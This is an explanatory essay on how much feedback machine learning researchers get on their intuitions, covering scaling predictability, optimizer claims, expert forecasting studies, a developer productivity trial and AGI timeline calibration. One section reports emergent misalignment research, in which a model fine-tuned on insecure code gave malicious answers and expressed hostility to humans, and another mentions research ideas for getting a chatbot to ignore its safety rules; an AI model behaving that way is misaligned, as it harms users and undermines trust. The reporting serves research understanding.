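Often a researcher only needs to know which of two options will work better in a large training run. DataDecide tests how well small models predict this for training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three seeds for each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at a billion parameters. At 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

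Predictability depends heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models are enough to predict which datasets will do well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing smaller than the full-size run helps. Predictions also improve when researchers measure the probability that a small model gives to the right answer, instead of only counting right answers. With this measure, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final run's computation.

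The 80% success rate includes easy pairs, in which one dataset is clearly worse. Magnusson and colleagues also set the learning rate by the same rule for every dataset, while a company would tune it for the dataset it had chosen. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison in which slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better. When they trained the small models at a very low learning rate instead, the models' ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters.

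Both studies stop at a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They don't show how often the option that does best in a small run also does best in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Optimizers that looked twice as fast

Tests of new optimizers show how experiments can mislead the people who run them. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. For years, AdamW has been the usual optimizer for language models, and many papers have presented alternatives that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

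In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten of these alternatives after carefully tuning every optimizer, including AdamW. Many of the earlier papers had compared their method with AdamW on a widely copied set of hyperparameters. Changing only the learning rate in that set made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a gain as many papers claimed for their new optimizers. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times, and average benchmark scores did not improve. They also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training, so the one that leads halfway through may finish behind.

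Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks. They used rules to adjust the hyperparameters for model size, and three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had chosen the hyperparameters for their largest models with a fitted formula, which they had checked with a full search only for AdamW. Imperfect tuning of the new optimizers could explain some of the decline. But the two teams also used different amounts of training data, and neither went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so the question remains open. In both studies, the new optimizers were at most about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW when compared fairly.

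Someone who invents an optimizer and compares it with an untuned AdamW gets quick, clear, but wrong feedback that the invention works. This is close to what Hogarth meant by a wicked environment.

### Benchmark scores are less regular than loss

People mostly care about what a model can do, which benchmarks measure more directly than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on whether losses in small models predict benchmark scores in larger ones. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

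Benchmark scores can be hard to predict partly because benchmarks usually mark answers as either right or wrong, an explanation that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes from earlier work. The probability a model gives to the right answer can rise smoothly while its score stays flat and then jumps. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 20%, and the most likely wrong answer 35%. If a larger model raises the right answer to 30% and the wrong answer stays at 35%, it has improved a lot but still scores nothing. A slightly larger model that raises the right answer to 36% gets full marks.

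Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks. Their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used in the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

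The two findings are compatible because they come from very different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method and the ratio of data to parameters fixed and fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance. They also extrapolated much less far than Marin did for loss. Benchmark scores seem fairly predictable for the next model in a series, but much less so across a mixture of models, tasks and methods.

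Loss is a good guide to benchmark scores as long as the training data stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrased text fell on a single curve relating loss to ability. Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship breaks when the data changes. Developers also train models further after the main run, for example to make them follow instructions, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change benchmark scores substantially without changing the computation used in the main run. Even a perfect forecast of a future model's loss would therefore leave its scores uncertain.

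### Can anyone predict the result of a single change?

Most everyday experiments change one thing about a working system to see if it gets better. In October 2026, two studies tested whether AI models could predict the results of such experiments. A good prediction by a person or a model shows that usable cues exist, but a bad one may only mean that the predictor missed them.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started with working solutions to eight small problems, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. AI models proposed changes to these solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then made them. Five models predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. Across 269 outcomes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best. It got the direction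 of the change in score right 82% of the time and explained about half the variance (R² = 0.49, where 1 would mean that predictions and outcomes moved exactly in line).

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change had a real effect of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Its R² ranged from 0.94 for spotting toxic comments to 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, Opus 5.5 predicted that a tenfold stronger penalty on complicated solutions would do serious harm, but the change improved the score by one standard deviation.

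The half of the variance that Opus 5.5's predictions missed could come from noise or from cues that the model failed to use. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they don't know how well a perfect predictor would do. In a side test on three of the problems, two AI models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result both times. That suggests that the results are fairly repeatable and that a better predictor could explain more of the variance. However, the experiments were tiny, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and none involved training a large language model.

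Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used longer projects to measure research taste, which is skill in choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. They keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. One similar task they published is to choose the best training data from a huge pool of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The test-taker, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI model, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The test-taker then decides what to try next. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computation on a single graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

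Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of 20 AI models, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them.

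The multipliers are evidence that valid cues exist. If nobody could tell a promising experiment from a poor one, choosing carefully would save little computation, and the multipliers would all be close to 1. But GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a multiplier of only 0.03. Older models may also have done badly for other reasons, such as giving unclear instructions, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

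Human experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.608. To estimate how much of this error was due to chance, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.211. So about a third of the simple guess's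 error is noise, and up to two thirds may be predictable. The best AI models had an average error roughly halfway between 0.211 and 0.608. The true minimum error is probably a little higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding model might carry out the same idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks are deliberately easy to check and have unusually quick feedback. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The tasks also reward familiar methods. The team classified 540 final submissions by AI models and found no truly new component in any of them, or in any of the human submissions. TasteVal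 therefore provides evidence of cues about how to adjust and combine known methods, but little evidence about whether anyone can predict which new idea will work.

### Small runs, the largest runs and benchmark scores

Small training runs are regular enough that researchers can find real patterns in them if they tune each method fairly and repeat experiments. Otherwise, they may learn false patterns.

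For the largest runs, loss is highly predictable as long as the method stays the same, but this helps people who calculate it from a fitted curve more than people who rely on intuition. Intuition matters more for choices the curve doesn't cover, such as whether to adopt a new optimizer. Researchers make those choices mostly from the results of small runs, which can be misleading, and a team that trains one huge model rarely finds out how the alternative would have done.

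Benchmark scores are less regular than loss at any size. They are fairly predictable from one model to the next in a series of similar models, but a change in the data or the later training can break the pattern. Anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do in several years has to allow for many such changes.

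## How well researchers judge experiments

If practice has taught researchers to recognize patterns in machine learning experiments, their skill should be clearest in tasks that give results within minutes.

### Tuning a network in two hours

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people up to two hours each to find good hyperparameters for a small neural network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The 15 hyperparameters included the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Participants watched the loss change during each run, could stop a run that looked bad, and learned the network's accuracy when a run finished. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each person's final hyperparameters, using different random seeds, and tested it on new images.

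People with more experience reached higher final accuracy. The Spearman correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that ranking people by experience and by accuracy gave the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings showed no tendency to agree. Experienced people also needed fewer tries to reach a given accuracy. The group tried 463 combinations, about 15 per person, so most people had plenty of chances to correct a bad start.

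Part of the experts' advantage came from knowing a simple rule, to start with the default settings, which doesn't require an eye for patterns. Eleven of the 15 settings began at commonly used values, and most people with some experience left these alone at first. Novices tended to change them straight away and usually explained their choices as guesses. Everyone who started from the defaults finished above 50% accuracy, whereas 320 random combinations averaged 42%. A novice who had been told to leave the defaults alone might therefore have closed much of the gap.

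The study is early and small, and it provides little evidence about veteran researchers, because its "experts" were the 11 people with more than nine months of experience. Eight others had none, so some of the correlation probably reflects the difference between beginners and everyone else. Anand and colleagues compared the groups with a test of how spread out the accuracies were, which does not show which group was more accurate on average. They recruited the novices from other fields through posters and emails, and the experienced participants through a deep learning course, so the groups may also have differed in programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn's 24 human experts worked on harder problems with similar feedback, but the study had no novices for comparison, so its results don't show how much experience helps.

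### Choosing between two ideas on paper

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) found much less skill. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, read descriptions of pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They predicted which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, slightly worse than a coin toss. An AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right for 64.4%.

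These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 45 pairs, of which the experts got 22 right and the system got 29. For random guesses on 45 pairs, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points. A panel that was right 60% of the time in the long run would still get 22 or fewer right about one time in twelve, so the experts' score is consistent with either no skill or modest skill. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time.

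The 45 pairs were probably also harder than average. Wen, Si and colleagues call them a challenging subset, although the only selection they describe is sampling from five popular topics. Their own system did worse on these pairs than on the full set of 1,585, where it was right 77% of the time.

Two other figures from the study don't favour the experts, although they seem to. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would each agree with the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts seem to have shared few hunches, right or wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues also picked out the best expert on each topic, and these five were right for 60% of the pairs. However, they were chosen using the same pairs they were then scored on. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average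 about 69%. Choosing the best scorer would raise the average less among experts who partly agree with each other, but 60% is still no sign of individual talent.

The AI system's results suggest that useful cues exist. Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. Wen, Si and colleagues raised its accuracy to 77% by training it on 6,000 earlier pairs, each labelled with the winning idea, and giving it summaries of related papers. When they instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%. They suspect that a model that starts near chance produces poor reasoning to learn from. The successful version learned directly from thousands of outcomes, which is close to how Simon thought people acquire intuition.

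Some of those cues might reflect what gets published more than which ideas work. Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a system could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this and found that the system did about equally well when the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

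The experts' poor score is consistent with the study of tuning because the two tasks are different. Someone tuning a network can make a bad guess, see the result a few minutes later and try something else. The researchers comparing ideas had to judge other people's methods from a summary, without trying anything out. The comparison groups also differed. Anand and colleagues compared experienced people with beginners, while Wen, Si and colleagues compared experts with chance and with a machine. A researcher could easily be better than a beginner at tuning and still be unable to tell which of two published methods works better. Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise would produce this kind of mixed record.

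Reading a lot of papers may not help researchers judge experiments as much as one would expect. Papers mostly report successes, so someone who reads widely learns about hundreds of ideas that worked and very few that failed. Readers also usually see the result along with the idea, so they rarely have to predict it.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Conference papers leave out most failures, but Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed ideas from proposal to result whether or not they worked. They took 43 ideas about how to prompt language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from an AI system. Experts had already rated the written proposals. They randomly gave each of 43 other researchers one idea to carry out. These researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers without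 knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI system.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Before the experiments, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the idea to work.

| Source of the ideas | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

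The reviewers clearly preferred the AI system's ideas as proposals. After the experiments the ranking reversed, but with so few ideas the new difference could be due to chance.

The average effectiveness rating for the researchers' own ideas hardly changed after the experiments were run, which is something like good calibration. But an average can be right even if the individual ratings are wrong. Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the reviewers had shown little discrimination between better and worse ideas. For the AI system's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. One reviewer had admitted that a proposal was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on how the experiments turned out.

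The correlation may be weak partly because different people rated the proposals and the papers. Reviewers often disagree even about the same finished paper, so their disagreement would weaken the correlation even if the first group had judged the ideas well. The second group could also mark a paper down for flaws in its experiments, such as a missing comparison with earlier methods. For six of the AI system's ideas, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human one, but excluding these ideas did not change the main result. The study shows that experts' ratings of a proposal are poor predictors of other experts' ratings of the paper. It is less direct evidence about whether experts can tell which ideas will work, and it covers only prompting methods.

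At 103 hours per idea, a full-time researcher working roughly 2,000 hours a year would find out how about 20 ideas turned out each year. By comparison, Wen, Si and colleagues trained their system on 6,000 pairs of ideas.

### Results that nobody was looking for

In early 2025 Owain Evans, Jan Betley and others reported a result they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when the team asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis.

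Evans told Filan (2025), in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, that the team discovered this by accident and had no theory that predicted it. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and noticed that the model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. Betley wondered if the rating was accurate and asked the model open-ended questions. Evans was sceptical at first, because the extra training might have broken the model and made its answers random.

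Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. The survey mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the research, quotes Evans's summary that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is a good way to test expectations, because people record them before learning the results and can't misremember them afterward. But Evans's summary doesn't include how many people took part or how they rated the other results on the list. The team also had a special reason to run a survey about this finding, since it had surprised them too, and one striking case isn't enough to estimate how often researchers' expectations are wrong.

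After publication, several people said the result was obvious. Evans told one of them about the survey, who replied that he disagreed with the researchers who had been surprised. Perhaps he would have predicted the result, but nobody can check without a written prediction. Another commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was still surprised.

Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from experiments. A researcher who wrongly remembers expecting a result will feel that it confirms her intuition when it should have corrected it, so even quick, accurate feedback can mislead her.

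### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also misjudge work that they do every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task.

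The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But according to the times they had logged themselves, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers were still fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. This is probably because developers find out how long each task took, but never how long the same task would have taken with the other method. To notice a 19% difference, they would have to compare many tasks and adjust for how hard each one was, which few people do in their heads.

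Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning experts, from leading AI companies and universities, to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, which was further from the actual result than the developers' own forecast. A group of 34 economists predicted 39%. The machine learning experts' greater knowledge of AI gave them no visible advantage, although they were forecasting only one trial.

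The slowdown result may well be out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) tested newer tools with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI appeared to cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

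If so, the 20% time saving that developers reported in 2025 may have become roughly true later. That wouldn't make their reports more accurate, because they were describing the tools they had just used. The interval around the original 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

People's own estimates have since become much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The group included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR expects gains in speed to exceed gains in value because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building an elaborate chart, that they wouldn't otherwise think worth the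 time.

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, which is much less than three times. But the survey involved different people and somewhat newer tools, and the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Still, METR found other reasons to doubt the highest estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

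### How researchers learn taste

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors new researchers, has an account of research taste that fits most of this evidence. He defines taste as the judgment behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose or whether an odd result deserves a closer look. He thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste much as a neural network learns, starting out bad at it and improving as they see more examples.

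Researchers get few examples to learn from for some kinds of decisions. A researcher may find out within minutes or days whether she designed an experiment well or read a graph correctly, but she may wait months or years to find out whether she picked a good research problem. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at running experiments long before they become good at choosing projects. He also finds that they usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

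He advises researchers to get more examples and learn more from each one. They should write down what they expect before an experiment, then work out afterwards whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or bad judgment. A written record would also protect them against hindsight bias. He suggests guessing the results of papers before reading them, though he warns that published work is a biased sample. He most recommends guessing a mentor's advice before hearing it. This gives fast feedback, but only on what the mentor thinks, so a student whose mentor has bad taste will learn the same bad taste.

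Nanda bases all this on his own experience and offers no measurements. He is more impressed by senior researchers' intuitions than the results on paired ideas would justify. He may be right, since senior researchers usually judge projects in their own area and can ask questions or run a quick test first. Or he may overrate them because their colleagues remember the good calls better than the bad ones. He thinks that improving one part of taste often improves the others, but that taste from other fields often carries over badly.

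A laboratory could test its researchers' intuitions about everyday experiments with fairly little effort. The researchers would write down a probability of success before each run, and after a few hundred runs their Brier scores would show who could tell good experiments from bad ones and who was overconfident. Testing how well they choose research projects would take far longer. Wen, Si and colleagues tested their experts on 45 outcomes, which were too few to distinguish modest skill from none, and someone who starts two projects a year would need more than 22 years to collect that many.

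## How little feedback multi-year forecasts provide

Researchers can't check a three-year forecast of AI capabilities until the three years are up, and a career includes only a few such periods. The table compares these forecasts with predictions about small experiments and about frontier training runs (the largest of their time), assuming a twelve-year career in which the researcher follows two frontier runs a year.

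| Prediction | Delay | Outcomes in twelve years | Clarity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small experiment | Minutes to days | Hundreds or thousands | Good, if the researcher repeats the run with new seeds |
| A frontier training run | Weeks to months | About 24 | Good for loss, worse for benchmark scores |
| AI capabilities in three years | Three years | Four separate periods | Depends on the wording of the forecast |

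Only four three-year periods fit into twelve years without overlapping. A researcher could collect over a hundred results in that time by making a new three-year forecast every month, but many of those forecasts would cover nearly the same period. Forecasts made in January and February of the same year share 35 of their 36 months, so one unexpected breakthrough would probably spoil both.

### Noticing that "80%" means 60%

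Suppose that events Dora calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, but events Felix calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. How many of their claims would we have to check to tell which of them is better calibrated?

Say we assume that a forecaster is well calibrated unless too few of the claims come true. We want to accuse someone like Dora of overconfidence at most 5% of the time, and to catch someone like Felix 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of independent claims is:

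n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]²

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single claim, 0.40 for Dora and 0.49 for Felix. The top 5% of a bell curve begins 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and the top 20% begins 0.842 above it. The numerator is 0.658 + 0.412 = 1.070. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5.35, and squaring that gives 28.6, so we need about 29 claims. We would call a forecaster overconfident if 19 or fewer of the 29 came true. Dora would do that badly about 5% of the time, and Felix about 79%.

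The people who tuned a network for Anand and colleagues tried about 15 combinations of settings in two hours. At that rate, someone who wrote down a probability before each try could collect 29 results in an afternoon. Collecting 29 results from frontier runs, at two a year, would take more than 14 years.

A forecaster who answers 20 questions in each of four three-year periods gets 80 results, but results from the same period are not independent. If computing power gets much cheaper or a new training method works well, AI will pass many tests early. A war that cut off the supply of chips would make it pass most of them late.

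If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, the average of n results has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of one result. The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent results the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, m = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, so each period is equivalent to about 1.9 independent results, and four periods to about 7.6. Even with eight independent results, a test that labels people overconfident when four or fewer claims come true would identify Felix only about 41% of the time and would mislabel Dora about 6% of the time. A forecaster would need about 15 periods, or 46 years, to collect the equivalent of 29 independent results.

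Asking more questions about the same period adds little feedback, because the results all depend on the same events. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a thousand questions provide slightly less information than two independent results.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty questions provide as much information as 6.9 independent ones, and four periods provide as much as about 28, which is almost enough. A forecaster could try to lower the correlation by choosing questions with little in common, such as the price of AI services and the skill of household robots. But an AGI date depends mostly on how fast AI advances overall, which is what the correlated questions have in common, so questions that depend less on overall progress also provide less evidence about AGI.

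### Lost forecasts and changing definitions

This calculation assumes that forecasters write down exact claims. A researcher who only mentions a date in conversation can easily misremember it years later, and hindsight bias makes them likely to remember it as more accurate than it was. The writer Benjamin Todd could check his forecasts because he had published numbers. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Todd reviewed that article in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that his figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. If he had written only that progress would be fast, he could have counted himself right without learning how far off he was.

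Even a written forecast of AGI may be hard to score, because the milestone keeps changing from one forecast to the next. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), requires AI to match people at most economically valuable work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

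Suppose that by 2030 AI does nearly all office work but cannot wire a house. A researcher who predicted AGI by 2030 could claim to have been right, and so could a colleague who predicted it would take until at least 2040. Neither would have much reason to change how they forecast.

One solution is to fix in advance how to decide the question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, does this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that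 such a system exists, so the panel that makes the forecasts also decides when they have come true. The definition is not quite settled, since a footnote in the same article gives the threshold as top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

### Experience that goes out of date

Twelve years of experience may also be less useful than it sounds because machine learning methods change. A fireground commander can still use what he learned about burning houses twenty years ago, but a researcher who spent years learning which features to design by hand for an image classifier can use much less of that knowledge now that neural networks learn the features themselves.

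Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, writes that the speed of progress surprises her again every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Her comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. She was explaining why she signed the statement, which calls for tools to control the pace of AI development, so her opinion is not typical, and she gives no record of her predictions. Still, her experience is hard to explain if feedback alone is enough to correct a forecaster's errors. If her errors always run in the same direction, she should be able to correct for them by expecting more progress than feels natural. She may already be doing so, with progress speeding up faster than she corrects.

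### Sutton's bitter lesson

Feedback from experiments could also mislead researchers about the long run, which would be worse than going out of date. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this happened repeatedly. He says that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a more general method that used far more computation eventually did better.

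Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened about twenty years later in Go, where the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but later abandoned them for neural networks.

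Sutton's explanation is that computation gets much cheaper over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". During a project, the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result. Suppose this knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with ten times the computation, but the program then stops improving. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the general program needs a little under seven years to catch up. A researcher could finish three clearly successful two-year projects before the general program overtakes the specialized one.

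This is a wicked environment for long-range forecasts, but researchers could still learn good intuitions from it about their next paper. The typhoid physician's feedback was false from the start, whereas Sutton's researchers correctly learned that human knowledge improved the program they were working on. That lesson misled them only if they took it as a sign of which approach would eventually win. People who trusted hand-built knowledge would probably have underestimated the speed of progress, because their approach required adding knowledge piece by piece.

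Sutton's evidence is four prominent examples that he chose knowing how each had ended. He mentions in passing one case where built-in knowledge kept its advantage, the use of convolution (applying the same pattern detector across an image) in modern vision networks, but he does not look for others. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of the essay, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The examples support the soft reading fairly well, but they are too few to establish the hard one. Rogers also asks whose knowledge the lesson is about, which matters for language models because they use enormous amounts of computation to learn from text that people wrote.

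Researchers who have learned Sutton's lesson may now make the opposite mistake and expect too much from computation. All his examples come from decades in which computation kept getting cheaper. A researcher who has spent a whole career watching larger models win has had no feedback on what happens when computation grows more slowly.

### Yearly forecasts and shared history

Researchers can get feedback sooner by forecasting one year ahead instead of three. A twelve-year career then contains twelve separate forecast periods. With twenty questions a year and the same correlation of 0.5, those periods provide about as much information as 23 independent results. Collecting the equivalent of 29 takes about 15 years rather than 46.

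People have started to practise forecasting AI progress one year at a time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey of such forecasts. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered things like revenue and public opinion.

Sometimes the feedback comes much sooner. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by December had happened in under three weeks. This strongly suggested that experts who had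 already answered had been too cautious. The survey was still open, so others could have seen the result before answering. But this was only one result, however many panellists learned from it.

Yearly feedback is especially useful to forecasters who have misjudged a steady rate of growth. Suppose someone expects task length to double every six months, but it doubles every four. The forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of eight after three. The first year's result reveals the error while there is still time to correct it. Yearly feedback is much less useful if progress in the later years depends on a method nobody has invented yet.

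Forecasters can also change their minds before any outcome is known. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November 2026, he and his co-authors all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Such evidence may well improve a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the earlier one was well calibrated, because something with a 50% chance of happening before 2029 can easily happen in 2027.

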